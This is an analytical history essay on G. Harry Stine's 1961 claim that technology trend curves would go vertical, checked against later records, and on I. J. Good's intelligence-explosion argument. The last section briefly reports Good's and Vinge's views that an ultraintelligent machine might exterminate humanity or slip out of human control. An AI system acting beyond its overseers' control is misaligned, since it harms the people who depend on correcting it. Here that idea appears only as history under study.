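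Each new type of vehicle improves quickly and then levels off as it reaches its practical limit, which gives an S-curve. By then another type, working on a different principle, has begun to rise from a low starting point to a much higher limit. The line across the tops of these S-curves, called an envelope curve, gets steeper in Stine's plot even though every curve beneath it flattens. He thought aeroplanes were levelling off in the 1950s just as rockets took over.

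On ordinary graph paper, the envelope looks flat for thousands of years and then shoots up. Stine replotted it on semi-logarithmic paper, where an exponential is a straight line, but the curve still bent upwards, so the percentage growth rate was rising. He then put time on a "reverse-log" scale, and the curve bent upwards again. He did not explain this scale, but it presumably spaces dates by the logarithm of the years left before a chosen end date. On such paper, a hyperbola that goes to infinity on that date becomes a straight line.

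Stine concluded that the curve went "asymptotic", meaning vertical, in 1982 or sooner. This does not follow from either bend. If the growth rate of speed rises by one percentage point every decade, the line on semi-logarithmic paper keeps bending upwards, but speed is still finite at every date. The bend on the second kind of paper depends on the chosen end date. A hyperbola bends upwards if that date is later than the date at which the hyperbola becomes infinite, and flattens if it is earlier. Stine gave neither the end date nor a formula, so nobody can check how he arrived at 1982.

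### Laymen, scientists and science fiction writers

Stine also ranked forecasters by the curve they assumed. He said laymen expected progress to level off from then on, while scientists expected it to continue in a straight line, adding the same amount every year. Science fiction writers, himself included, had used an exponential curve, and he now thought even this was too slow. Heinlein had offered much the same choice of curves in 1952, without assigning them to groups.

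Suppose four forecasters agree that a quantity stands at 100 and is growing by five per cent a year. The layman expects it to be a little over 100 in twenty years, the scientist 200 and the science fiction writer 265. The fourth forecaster, who expects hyperbolic growth from the same starting rate, predicts that it will reach infinity in exactly twenty years.

Stine rated science fiction writers' predictions an order of magnitude better than the scientists' but still several orders of magnitude short of reality. He did not say what he was measuring, and his dates do not support the ranking. He recalled that the writers had generally expected space flight around 1975 and a trip to the Moon or Mars around 2000. Their timetable was no bolder than that of Levitt, the planetarium director, though Levitt made his after Sputnik.

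Outside space flight, Stine's main example was nuclear energy. He wrote that scientists in 1930 did not expect a controlled nuclear reaction before 2000, but that it came ten years after 1930. He did not name the scientists, and the first reactor actually ran in December 1942. Projecting a steeper curve would not have helped them much, because in 1930 there was no series of earlier results leading toward a chain reaction. The neutron was discovered in 1932 and nuclear fission in 1938.

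### The space forecasts

Stine's argument looks strongest for space flight. Judith Merril collected several forecasts from the years after Sputnik in her introduction to the reprint, and the table compares them with the actual dates.

| Forecast | Person in space | Space station | Person to the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt, shortly after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
| *Look* magazine, early 1958 | 1970–80 | no date | 1990s |
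| Stine, about 1958 | 1967 | 1970 | no date |
| *Look* magazine, January 1960 | by the end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–69 |
| What happened | April 1961 | April 1971 | December 1968 (orbit), July 1969 (landing) |

The early forecasts, including Stine's own, put the first person in orbit far too late, even though Stine had worked with rockets for five years. Measured from the end of 1957, Levitt's predicted wait was about three times the actual wait for a person in space, 1.7 times for a space station and 3.6 times for a Moon landing.

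The *Look* timetable of January 1960 is a problem for Stine's thesis because it was largely accurate and appeared more than a year before he wrote that every forecast fell short. The magazine pooled the opinions of well-informed people, who predicted the first person in orbit to within months and were right about the Moon. Their dates for smaller items were too late. They expected the Echo satellite in 1963 and a Soviet Venus probe in early 1962, but Echo went up in August 1960 and the probe left in February 1961. Both they and Stine predicted a space station slightly too early.

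Readers in 1961 could not have known that the Moon forecast was good, but they could see that *Look* had made its date about 25 years earlier within two years. The landing also depended on a decision that no speed curve accounted for. President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing on 25 May 1961, the cover month of Stine's issue.

### The Air Force curve of 1953

Stine gave one example of a trend curve that predicted more accurately than the experts. He wrote that members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the speed curve in 1953 to convince people that space flight was becoming a reality and that the Air Force should get moving. They used it to predict that orbital velocity would be reached late in 1957 and escape velocity shortly afterwards. Sputnik reached orbit in October 1957, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 reached escape velocity in January 1959. If the story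 is true, the curve predicted the first orbit to within a few months, four years in advance.

There appears to be no evidence for the story independent of Stine. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, a post on technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, retells it as fact and concludes that the curve was right. But Kelly cites no Air Force document and relies on *The Spike*, by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, which also discusses Stine's essay. Stine may have heard the story from Colonel William O. Davis, a former chief of the office, with whom he was closely associated by 1961. That makes it more likely that some such curve existed, though Davis had reason to remember his old office as far-sighted.

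Accounts of the period by historians and officials are consistent with the story but do not confirm it. The office was then a small part of a command headquarters. Brigadier General Benjamin Holzman, who later led it, recalled in Air University's quarterly review (1960) that "research" had been a dirty word in the Air Force and that the office had often come close to extinction before Sputnik, so its staff needed persuasive graphs. Stine also thought the office was probably the first to treat trend curves as a serious aid to research management. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces modern technology forecasting to a 1945 report for the Army Air Forces by a committee under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, but that committee surveyed technologies one by one, so the two claims are compatible.

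If the officers did try to get the Air Force to act, they had little immediate success. A history released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, dates the first US space programme of any sort to 1954 and significant funding to 1956.

The recorded speeds are harder to reconcile with the story. According to The Technium, aircraft flew at 60 km/h in 1905 and 1,215 km/h at the end of 1953, so their speed had doubled about every eleven years. The Soviet announcement of Sputnik, which Air Force Magazine (2007) reprints, gave the satellite's speed as about 8,000 metres per second, or 28,800 km/h, nearly 24 times the 1953 aircraft record. At the old doubling rate, aircraft would not have reached that speed until the early 2000s.

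To get 1957, the officers must have used a much steeper formula or added rockets to the plot, and if they added rockets, they hardly needed the curve. An American two-stage rocket had already flown at over 8,000 km/h in 1949. In 1948, civilian scientists had told the Defense Department that an Earth satellite was clearly feasible, but that neither the Navy nor the Air Force had found a use for it that justified the cost. Kelly is therefore wrong that none of the technology existed in 1953. It was still unclear when a government would pay for a satellite, and the Soviet government reached orbit with a rocket it had built to carry nuclear warheads.

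In 1955 the United States approved a scientific satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Anyone who later recalled a bold forecast from 1953 could also easily have remembered its date as more exact than it was.

### No technology advances alone

Besides speed, Stine examined life expectancy, population, the length of historical cycles, controllable energy, the number of circuits in computers and the amount that young people have to learn. He held that all trend curves were rising rapidly and would become vertical before 2000. He complained that other writers pushed one trend to its limit "while everything else stood still". He thought a real forecast had to follow the connections between advances. Gadget A is impossible until somebody develops Metal B, but once Gadget A exists, it leads to Device C. Somebody then combines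 Device C with the findings of another science to make an instrument that a third field needs.

The essay's "wilder implications" follow from this. If nobody dies except by accident, should Stine's grandson buy life insurance or accident insurance? If a laboratory builds an anti-gravity machine, what happens to a helicopter company's chief designer? Society already restricts explosives and nuclear reactors to people with training, so what training should it require of someone who controls the energy of a star? These questions hold up better than the curves because they concern an invention's consequences and do not depend on its date.

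Stine's example of Gadget A waiting for Metal B shows that connections between technologies can slow progress as well as speed it up. A delay in Metal B delays everything that depends on it, so progress can go only as fast as the slowest input allows. Stine considered only how these connections speed progress up. For instance, he dismissed the idea that starvation, birth control or mass destruction might halt population growth, on the grounds that his other curves ruled them out.

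Stine had also drawn all the curves in the same way, so none could serve as an independent check on the others. His energy curve, for example, made travel near the speed of light look feasible. A 100-ton ship at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light would carry kinetic energy equal to roughly 150 million megatons of explosive. The Sun emits that much energy in less than two thousandths of a second, and Stine's curve gave every individual the Sun's output by 1981. The speed and energy extrapolations made each other seem plausible, although neither was better supported than the other.

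Stine concluded that if such changes were coming, people should do "a little engineering and planning in advance" to have some control over them. He compared this to a business planning to repay a bond on a known date. But the business also knows how much it will owe and to whom, whereas Stine could offer only a date. He wanted science fiction to supply the rest, since he saw it as the only medium in which people could work through the consequences beforehand. That is a modest and reasonable use for science fiction, though it is hard to reconcile with curves that no amount of starvation or birth control could change.

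### Whether the curve supports the conclusion

Stine's inference works only if horses, ships, trains, aircraft and rockets belong to a single process. This is somewhat plausible, because when one kind of vehicle nears its limit, people who want more speed have a reason to put money and talent into another. *Anticipating the Next Technology* (2021) notes that products from different manufacturers, with different designs, often fall close to a single curve that is exponential or steeper. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports faster-than-exponential growth in measured computing performance. But such studies follow devices that do similar work over a limited period, whereas Stine's curve covers some 32,000 years, during most of which nobody was trying to beat the previous record.

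In *STINE*, a mailing-list post that gives a passage from his book, Broderick (1997) called the trend curves "totally bogus" because he thought they were idle lines joining four or five separate histories. He compared them with athletics, where records keep falling but no runner will ever cover a mile in a tenth of a second. The comparison is a little unfair, because Stine argued that a new vehicle takes over from the one that has reached its limit, much as a cyclist would take over from the runner. But changing vehicles avoids only the limits specific to a vehicle, and the speed of light applies to all of them. Stine expected a single breakthrough to produce infinite speed, but if every vehicle levels off, as he insisted, no finite number of new vehicles will do so.

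The choice of points matters as much as the choice of vehicles. Any two points determine a simple hyperbola, and different pairs of Stine's own figures give hyperbolas that go to infinity at very different dates. The hyperbola through his two railway speeds goes to infinity in 1911, the one through the first aeroplane and the speed of sound in 1947 in 1949, and the one through the horse of 2000 BC and the train of 1905 in about 3100. Stine was fitting a line to all the points at once, but the result still depends on which ones he included.

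Several of those points are also doubtful. The fastest clippers of the 1850s reached about 25 mph, so no ship sailed at 40 mph in 1800. No pilot reached twice the speed of sound until November 1953. Even an accurate figure can depend on how speed is measured. Stine's 30 mph for 1903 is about the airspeed of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, but its ground speed, against a strong wind, was less than 7 mph.

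Stine admitted that a trend curve does not show how the next speed will be reached, and that he had no idea himself. But since no known engine could follow the curve, he concluded that "a true scientific breakthrough of major importance" had to be on its way, probably within a few years. This assumes that speed must stay on the curve, and the only evidence for that was that a faster vehicle had appeared four or five times before. With so short a record, the lack of any candidate for the next vehicle is at least as good a reason to doubt the curve.

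Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast for computer chips was also an extrapolation, but it soon had a causal explanation. The Technium recounts how the engineer Carver Mead worked out that smaller transistors would make chips cheaper and faster while using less power. Engineers then knew what they had to do to keep up with the forecast, and the industry eventually turned the expected pace into a road map with dates. Knowing the causes of a trend also helps people see when it may end. TFI, a technology-forecasting firm, warns that extrapolation often fails because a change in the forces behind a trend can alter it quickly and dramatically, and Stine had identified no such forces to watch.

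The record of underestimates is real and extends beyond space flight. At a 1964 conference in New York, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer of silicon. Moore, whose own team was struggling to make a handful, thought this ridiculous, but the industry achieved it. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments forecast that the industry would make 750 million gates a year within about a decade, which Moore later called a ridiculously large underestimate. Someone who knew of many such cases would be right to expect an advance sooner than the next expert predicted.

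But past errors also indicate how much to shorten a forecast's waiting time. Levitt's waiting times were up to about three and a half times too long, so a reader who had learned from his errors might divide a similar forecast by two or three, which still gives a finite date. The necessary correction also shrinks as forecasters learn, as *Look*'s did between 1958 and 1960. And Stine cited only forecasts that events had overtaken, leaving out those that had predicted advances too early. He made a forecast of that kind himself when he wrote that laboratories had very probably achieved controlled fusion already and that commercial use was only years away.

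### What Stine said afterwards

Stine returned to the subject in "Science Fiction Is Still Too Conservative!", which appeared in *Analog* in January 1985, according to Author Wars. The speed curve should have gone vertical three years earlier. Broderick, who dates the sequel to 1986, found that Stine avoided mentioning his most extravagant trends. Stine now wrote that, barring very bad luck and poor management, people in a hundred years would be "many, rich, and largely in control of the forces of nature". The futurist Herman Kahn had used a very similar phrase in 1976, but he allowed two hundred years.

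Broderick also asked Stine about the 1961 predictions while writing his book. In *Re*, a reply to Sullivan on the same mailing list, Broderick (1996) reports that Stine "didn't back off" and answered only that science fiction was still too conservative. Broderick was less dismissive than his "totally bogus" suggests. He thought that parts of a plausible future might resemble Stine's projections given another fifty or a hundred years, and Sullivan likewise allowed that Stine might be more right than wrong in outline. But the original forecast covered only twenty-one years, so extending it by that much abandons its dates, which were the only thing the curves had contributed.

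## What happened to the curves Stine extrapolated

Every date Stine read off his curves has passed. Four of the curves concern things that people have kept measuring since 1961, and the table compares his forecasts for them with the record.

| Curve | Stine's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Near-infinite for crewed vehicles by 1982 | About 24,790 mph in 1969, still the record in 2026 |
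| Energy | One person controls the Sun's output by 1981 | About 2,300 watts per person in 2025, too little by a factor of 10²³ |
| Lifespan | Only accidents kill people born after 2000 | World life expectancy of about 74 years |
| Computing | Four billion circuits in a computer by 1970 | Four billion transistors on one processor around the start of 2012 |

### Speed

Apollo 10's three astronauts set the crewed speed record on 26 May 1969, when they returned from the Moon at about 24,790 mph. The crew of Artemis II, who flew around the Moon in April 2026, came within 130 mph of it. Dawn's *Artemis astronaut describes charring on heat shield* (2026) gives NASA's figure of 24,664 mph for Artemis II. It also reports that the pilot, Victor Glover, saw Mach 38.89, or 29,839 mph, on the capsule's screens and thought NASA might revise its number.

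The two readings probably describe the same speed. Multiplying 38.89 by the speed of sound at sea level gives 29,839 mph, but sound travels more slowly in the cold air at high altitude, so the same Mach number means fewer miles per hour there. The crew did set a distance record of 252,756 miles from Earth, according to OPB's *Artemis II's moon-traveling astronauts return home to cheers after a record-breaking trip* (2026).

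Two missions 57 years apart reached almost the same speed because gravity largely determines it. A capsule that falls back from the Moon arrives at slightly less than Earth's escape velocity of about 25,000 mph, whichever rocket launched it. To go much faster, a crew would have to return from somewhere more distant, such as Mars, or carry far more fuel.

Uncrewed craft have flown faster. The Parker Solar Probe reached 430,000 mph on 24 December 2024 and has matched that speed on later passes, as NASA (2025) reports. This is 17 times Apollo 10's speed but only 0.06 per cent of the speed of light. The probe gains most of its speed by falling towards the Sun.

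A plain exponential fits the history of speed better than Stine's curve does. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, drew a line from a steam locomotive moving at about one metre per second in 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe leaving the Solar System at 17 kilometres per second in 2015. The line rises by 4.72 per cent a year, doubling every fifteen years. Heller did not claim that this growth would continue.

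But Heller's growth rate depends on his choice of end date. Voyager 1 had reached roughly his final speed by the time it passed Saturn in 1980, so his two speeds also fit growth of 5.7 per cent a year until 1980 and none for the next 35 years. If crewed speed had kept growing at Heller's rate after Apollo 10, the Artemis II astronauts would have travelled at about 340,000 mph.

For ordinary passengers, the speed curve levelled off before Stine wrote about it. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil calculates in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* that intercontinental travel sped up from 35 km/h on the liners of 1900 to 885 km/h on the Boeing 707 of 1958. Today's Boeing 787 cruises only a few per cent faster.

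### Energy

The world's total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, thirteen orders of magnitude less than the Sun's output of 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts (NASA, *Basic Facts about the Sun*). Stine forecast that much power for a single person. Divided among 8.3 billion people, the 2025 supply is about 2,300 watts each, twenty-three orders of magnitude less than he forecast.

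World energy demand has grown sixfold in 75 years, or about 2.4 per cent a year. At that rate it would take almost 1,300 more years to match the Sun's output. Energy per person has grown by less than one per cent a year because the population more than tripled. At that rate, one person's share would take nearly 7,000 years to match the Sun's output. Stine expected nuclear power to push the curve up, but the Energy Institute finds that fossil fuels provided 86 per cent of the world's energy in 2025, while nuclear plants generated 8.8 per cent of its electricity.

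Stine did see one difficulty, and asked where so much energy could go after it was used. It could not go anywhere on Earth, which receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. If a person released the Sun's full output here, it would be enough to blow the planet apart in about a week.

### Lifespan

Many people born after 2000 have already died of natural causes, though the oldest are only 25 and nobody can yet say how long the rest will live. About 26 of every thousand babies born worldwide die before their first birthday, according to INED's *All countries*, a table the French demographic institute compiles from United Nations estimates. That is more than three million deaths a year, most of them from premature birth, complications of delivery and infections.

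A looser version of the forecast would give medicine until this generation grows old to abolish ageing. Sullivan thought in 1996 that Stine might prove largely right if nanotechnology succeeded quickly. World life expectancy has risen by only about four months a year since the middle of the twentieth century, from 47 years to 74. For death from old age to keep receding, an old person's remaining life expectancy would have to stop shrinking as that person ages.

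Much of the past gain in life expectancy came from fewer children dying. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) studied people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Among those born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If this had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods predicted gains 37 to 52 per cent smaller for those born from 1939 to 2000, with no birth year reaching an average of 100.

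Andrade and colleagues analyzed the slowdown by age in Switzerland and found that more than half of it arose because so few children under five now die. Those deaths are already on record, so a better forecast for the elderly would not change that part of the result. But when they tested their methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, several of the methods underestimated how long people lived, so the future slowdown may be milder than forecast.

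*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for optimism. It compared 450 regions of Western Europe and found that average yearly gains in life expectancy had roughly halved since the 1990s, to 55 days for men and 35 for women by 2018–19. But gains held fairly steady in the regions where people live longest, which would be odd if those populations were close to a ceiling.

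*Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* likewise finds that the age at which death rates level off has risen in two episodes, the second among people born between 1910 and 1950, and concludes that the maximum length of life is not fixed. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest verified lifespan. None of this research points to anything like Stine's curve, since even the leading regions gain only two or three months of life expectancy a year.

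### Computing and Moore's law

Stine estimated that the human brain has four billion "neural circuits", a term he did not define, and thought computer engineers might match that number by 1970, in one large machine or many linked ones. Neuroscientists now count about 86 billion neurons, each with many connections, but it is fairer to judge his forecast by his own figure.

Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Linking computers would not have closed the gap, because the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, connected only about a dozen sites at the end of 1970. The first processor with more than four billion transistors was a graphics chip that AMD launched around the start of 2012, although some memory chips had passed that number earlier. Stine was about forty years early for a single processor. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion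 transistors, on two joined pieces of silicon. AMD's chip drew the pictures in video games. Matching Stine's figure for the brain did not by itself produce a machine that thinks, and he had left open whether it would.

Gordon Moore's forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) was much more careful. It started from the cost per component. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over all of them, but a more complicated chip is also more likely to have a fault. Beyond a certain number of components, the cost of the faulty chips exceeds the saving. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that number had been doubling every year.

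According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964. He forecast 65,000 components per chip by 1975 because sixteen yearly doublings from a single transistor in 1959 give 65,536. He expected about 1,000 per chip in 1970, and at that density Stine's computer would have needed four million chips.

Moore's five data points were no better a basis than Stine had, but Moore also checked whether anyone could build what the line predicted. A quarter of a square inch would hold 65,000 components at the precision manufacturers had already achieved. He thought the heat would be manageable because every component on a flat chip is close to a surface that can be cooled. He also saw no law of physics that made faulty chips unavoidable.

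Moore forecast that the number of components would double ten times in ten years. It doubled nine times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so his forecast was too high by about a factor of two. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributes a factor of about 20 in the growth since 1959 to larger chips, 32 to finer lines, and about 100 to cleverer design of circuits and devices, for a combined factor of about 64,000.

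He expected the first two to continue. But designers had already removed most of the wasted space, and he thought they could gain only another factor of four. The doubling time would therefore lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. This forecast held up for more than three decades. Starting from 65,000 components in 1975, doubling every two years gives four billion in 2007, within five years of AMD's processor.

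Stine's picture of one technology taking over from another also suits computing better than transport. The computer scientist Jim Gray argued in *What Next?* (1999) that the industry had kept up exponential growth for a century by inventing a way around each barrier, and that progress seemed to be accelerating. He added that no exponential can continue for ever.

*Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) found that the computing power particle physicists could buy for a million dollars had doubled every 1.3 years for three decades, roughly a nine-million-fold gain. The purchases were also compatible with a marked slowdown from about 2010.

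### Schooling, knowledge and cultural cycles

Stine thought the amount young people had to learn was rising along the same kind of curve. He gave twelve years of school as the minimum in 1961 and sixteen or more for a profession. An American high-school diploma still takes twelve years and a bachelor's degree sixteen. But the share of American adults over 25 with a four-year degree has risen from about eight per cent in 1960 to nearly forty per cent now.

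But years in school do not measure how much there is to know. Knowledge could grow enormously while courses stayed the same length, because people can specialise, look things up or learn at work. Nobody has a unit for total knowledge, and counts of scientific papers measure only how much is published. Stine's question about whether people would have to study throughout their working lives was more useful than his curve.

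Stine's claim that historical cycles were getting shorter is too vague to test. He counted eight centuries for Rome's rise and fall, but for the British Empire he counted only the years of its breakup, not the centuries it took to build. He put the current "cultural cycle" at about twenty years without saying what begins or ends one. Without such a definition, a historian can find a cycle of almost any length by choosing the events afterwards.

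### Why chips kept improving

Only some technologies improve rapidly. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, covered 1,757 fields of invention and estimated rates from 1.9 per cent a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8 per cent for one kind of network software. They measured performance for only 30 technologies and inferred the other rates from patent citations, so individual figures are uncertain. Performance in the measured technologies grew at a roughly constant percentage rate over the long run. This supports Stine's view that a technology can keep improving after particular devices level off, but not the upward bend in his curves that produced his dates.

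Smil's figures for older industries are much lower. American maize yields have risen by about two per cent a year since 1950, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by 1.7 per cent a year between 1950 and 2010. IEEE Spectrum puts most gains in energy, materials and transport at between 1.5 and 3 per cent a year.

Physics explains much of the difference. Doubling a vehicle's speed takes four times the kinetic energy, and as Heller points out, no further doubling is possible beyond half the speed of light. Shrinking a transistor brings no such penalty, and in 1975 Moore said that components were still far larger than the limits set by atoms and electrons.

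Hard disks are a good test because the same industry built them for the same customers. Their capacity grew quickly, but their speed, which depended on a spinning disk and a moving arm, lagged far behind, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*. Demand and engineering talent were much the same for both, so the moving parts probably caused the lag.

Cost and demand also favoured chips. Crossing the Atlantic took more than six days at the speed of the 1900 liners and a little over six hours in a Boeing 707, so doubling the speed would save only about three more hours. Concorde offered this from 1976 to 2003, but few people would pay the fares, and only fourteen entered airline service. In space, governments were the only customers for speed. After the last Apollo flight to the Moon in 1972, no crew went back until Artemis II. Chips, however, kept attracting new buyers as they got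 cheaper. In 1965, Moore was already thinking of home computers and portable communications equipment.

Computers also help people design better computers, whereas a faster rocket does little to help anyone design the next one. Moore suggested in 1965 that software might turn a circuit diagram into a finished design without special engineering, and chip designers now depend on such tools. More broadly, Singh and colleagues find that technologies whose patents link many other inventions tend to improve faster, possibly because they benefit more from advances elsewhere.

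It is harder to say how much this feedback contributed. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Magee in which performance kept growing exponentially even when the number of patents did not, and they take this as a sign that Moore's law does not depend on effort. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2020. They estimated that the number of researchers needed to keep chip density doubling had grown more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s.

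Their measure seems better, since a patent may represent a week's work or ten years'. If they are right, better computers did not help engineers enough to offset the growing difficulty of each step, and companies had to keep hiring. Moore's doubling time also lengthened, whereas Stine's curves depended on doubling times continuing to shrink.

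## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, 1959 to 1965

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked on German naval codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, thought that the help computers give their designers would become overwhelming once a machine could design computers better than engineers could. He described a mechanism, which Stine's argument lacked, and did not plot a curve of past progress. He developed the idea between a lecture at IBM in December 1958 and a long paper published in 1965.

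### From perceptrons to the baby Newton

The lecture was about perceptrons, networks of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart without a programmed rule. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) was polite about the project but not very impressed. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and Good listed the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions.

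Good discussed the consequences of success only on the last page. He thought that once somebody had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design an even better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. This might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

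Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore favoured the slower work of simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Von Neumann had described a similar threshold in lectures he gave in 1949, which were not published until 1966. He thought that automata above a certain size could produce others more complex than themselves.

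Good's next version appeared in an anthology of what he called "partly-baked ideas". In the opening chapter of *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) wrote that it is often better to be "stimulating and wrong than boring and right". His own chapter on computers, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), adds a route to the explosion. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were in human form. Good inferred that the main problem was to match a small lizard, and that the rest would follow in stages:

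1. Engineers match the mental potential of a small lizard, an animal that could never learn draughts.
2. At many times the expense, they build one with the latent intelligence of a baby.
3. For a small percentage more, they reach the level of "the baby Newton and better".
4. They educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one.

The remark about draughts was shrewd, because skill at board games was a poor guide to how far engineers had come. Programs already played draughts in 1962, but no machine could do what a lizard does. The inference from evolution is weaker. In 1959 Good had called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and expected engineers to do much better. If he was right, the time evolution took over each stage is little guide to how hard that stage will be for engineers.

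After the last step, Good expected an "explosive" development in science, which a note defines as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Medicine would advance enormously every month. Eliminating disease would cause overpopulation, and efficient robots would cause unemployment, so the machines would have to give political and economic advice to make up for the problems they had created. He wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines might hold a summit conference by satellite and decide to connect to each other.

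Good's guess for all this was 1978, twenty years after the IBM lecture, in which he had allowed twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", for a really useful artificial brain. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early AI predictions for Open Philanthropy, gives Good's cost estimate as 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good based it on the brain's ten billion or so cortical neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches. But he thought he might have overestimated, because future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron.

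### The paper of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the version of the argument that people now quote. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

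All this takes up one paragraph in a paper of more than fifty pages. Most of the rest is a theory of the brain, because Good thought nobody could design such a machine without understanding more about the brain, human thought or both. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that keep one another active for a moment. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that different assemblies can share. When an assembly stops firing, some of its subassemblies stay active and help start the next one. Good suggested that these active subassemblies embody the meaning of what a person has just heard.

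Good thought meaning served to save storage. If people can express each proposition in a hundred ways, a brain that stored every wording separately would need 10,000 links to connect two propositions, one for each pair of wordings, while a brain that stored meanings would need only one. A machine that handled language would need to save storage in the same way, but its builders would not have to solve every problem of semantics first. Good expected a large artificial neural network to learn meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does. A connection that helped to produce a successful response would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and an unused connection would have a small chance of weakening. He also proposed linking the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers. The radios now seem dated, but current AI systems similarly use large networks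 that learn language from training.

Good borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". At the exchange rate of the time, this was more than a hundred thousand years of world output, so the figure is better read as a joke about how far ordinary accounting would fail. He also noted that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

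Simulating every neuron at ten dollars each would cost about $100 billion, two hundred times Good's central estimate of 1962. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", about $280 million, and even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first. He hoped that people working very closely with computers would achieve enough by about 1980 to encourage larger grants.

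Good's attitude to danger is harder to pin down. He opens the paper by writing that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", but gives little direct support for this. He wrote that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems created by "microbes and men" and those it caused itself. These are reasons the machine might help, but he did not show that people would die out without one, or that an early machine would be safer than a late one. In 1959 he had wanted to lengthen the transition so that people could adapt.

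Good also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers (2010) quotes the passage in *The Singularity* but stops just before this condition. The condition matters because people would depend on the machine to learn how to control it, and they would have no reason to trust its advice unless it were already docile. Vinge later objected that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool.

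In his conclusions, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. By 1970, according to Muehlhauser, Good expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. That was sixteen years later than the date he had given in the IBM lecture twelve years before, and the expected wait had grown from twenty years to twenty-four. Both dates were too early, contrary to Stine's complaint that experts always expected advances too late. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) also suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

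### The argument step by step

A book extract by the writer James Barrat, published by Gizmodo, calls Good's paragraph "a simple and elegant proof". It is short enough to look like one, but it needs at least five premises:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. A machine better than any that people could design would also be better than its designer, and the same holds at every later step.
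4. Somebody, or the machine itself, actually carries out the redesigns.
5. The redesigns follow one another fast enough to leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument assumes that an ultraintelligent machine can be built. This premise does not depend on a particular date, so the dates he missed do not refute it. B. V. Bowden had objected on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. He offered no evidence for that ratio. It resembles his 1962 claim that a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby. Both assume that a modest increase in size or spending produces a great increase in intelligence.

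The sizes of natural brains give this assumption mixed support. Good observed in 1959 that chimpanzees have almost as many cortical neurons as people, so a small difference in neuron count can accompany a large difference in intellect. But he also cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and could only joke that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. Structure evidently matters as well as size, and Good did not know what finding the right structure would cost.

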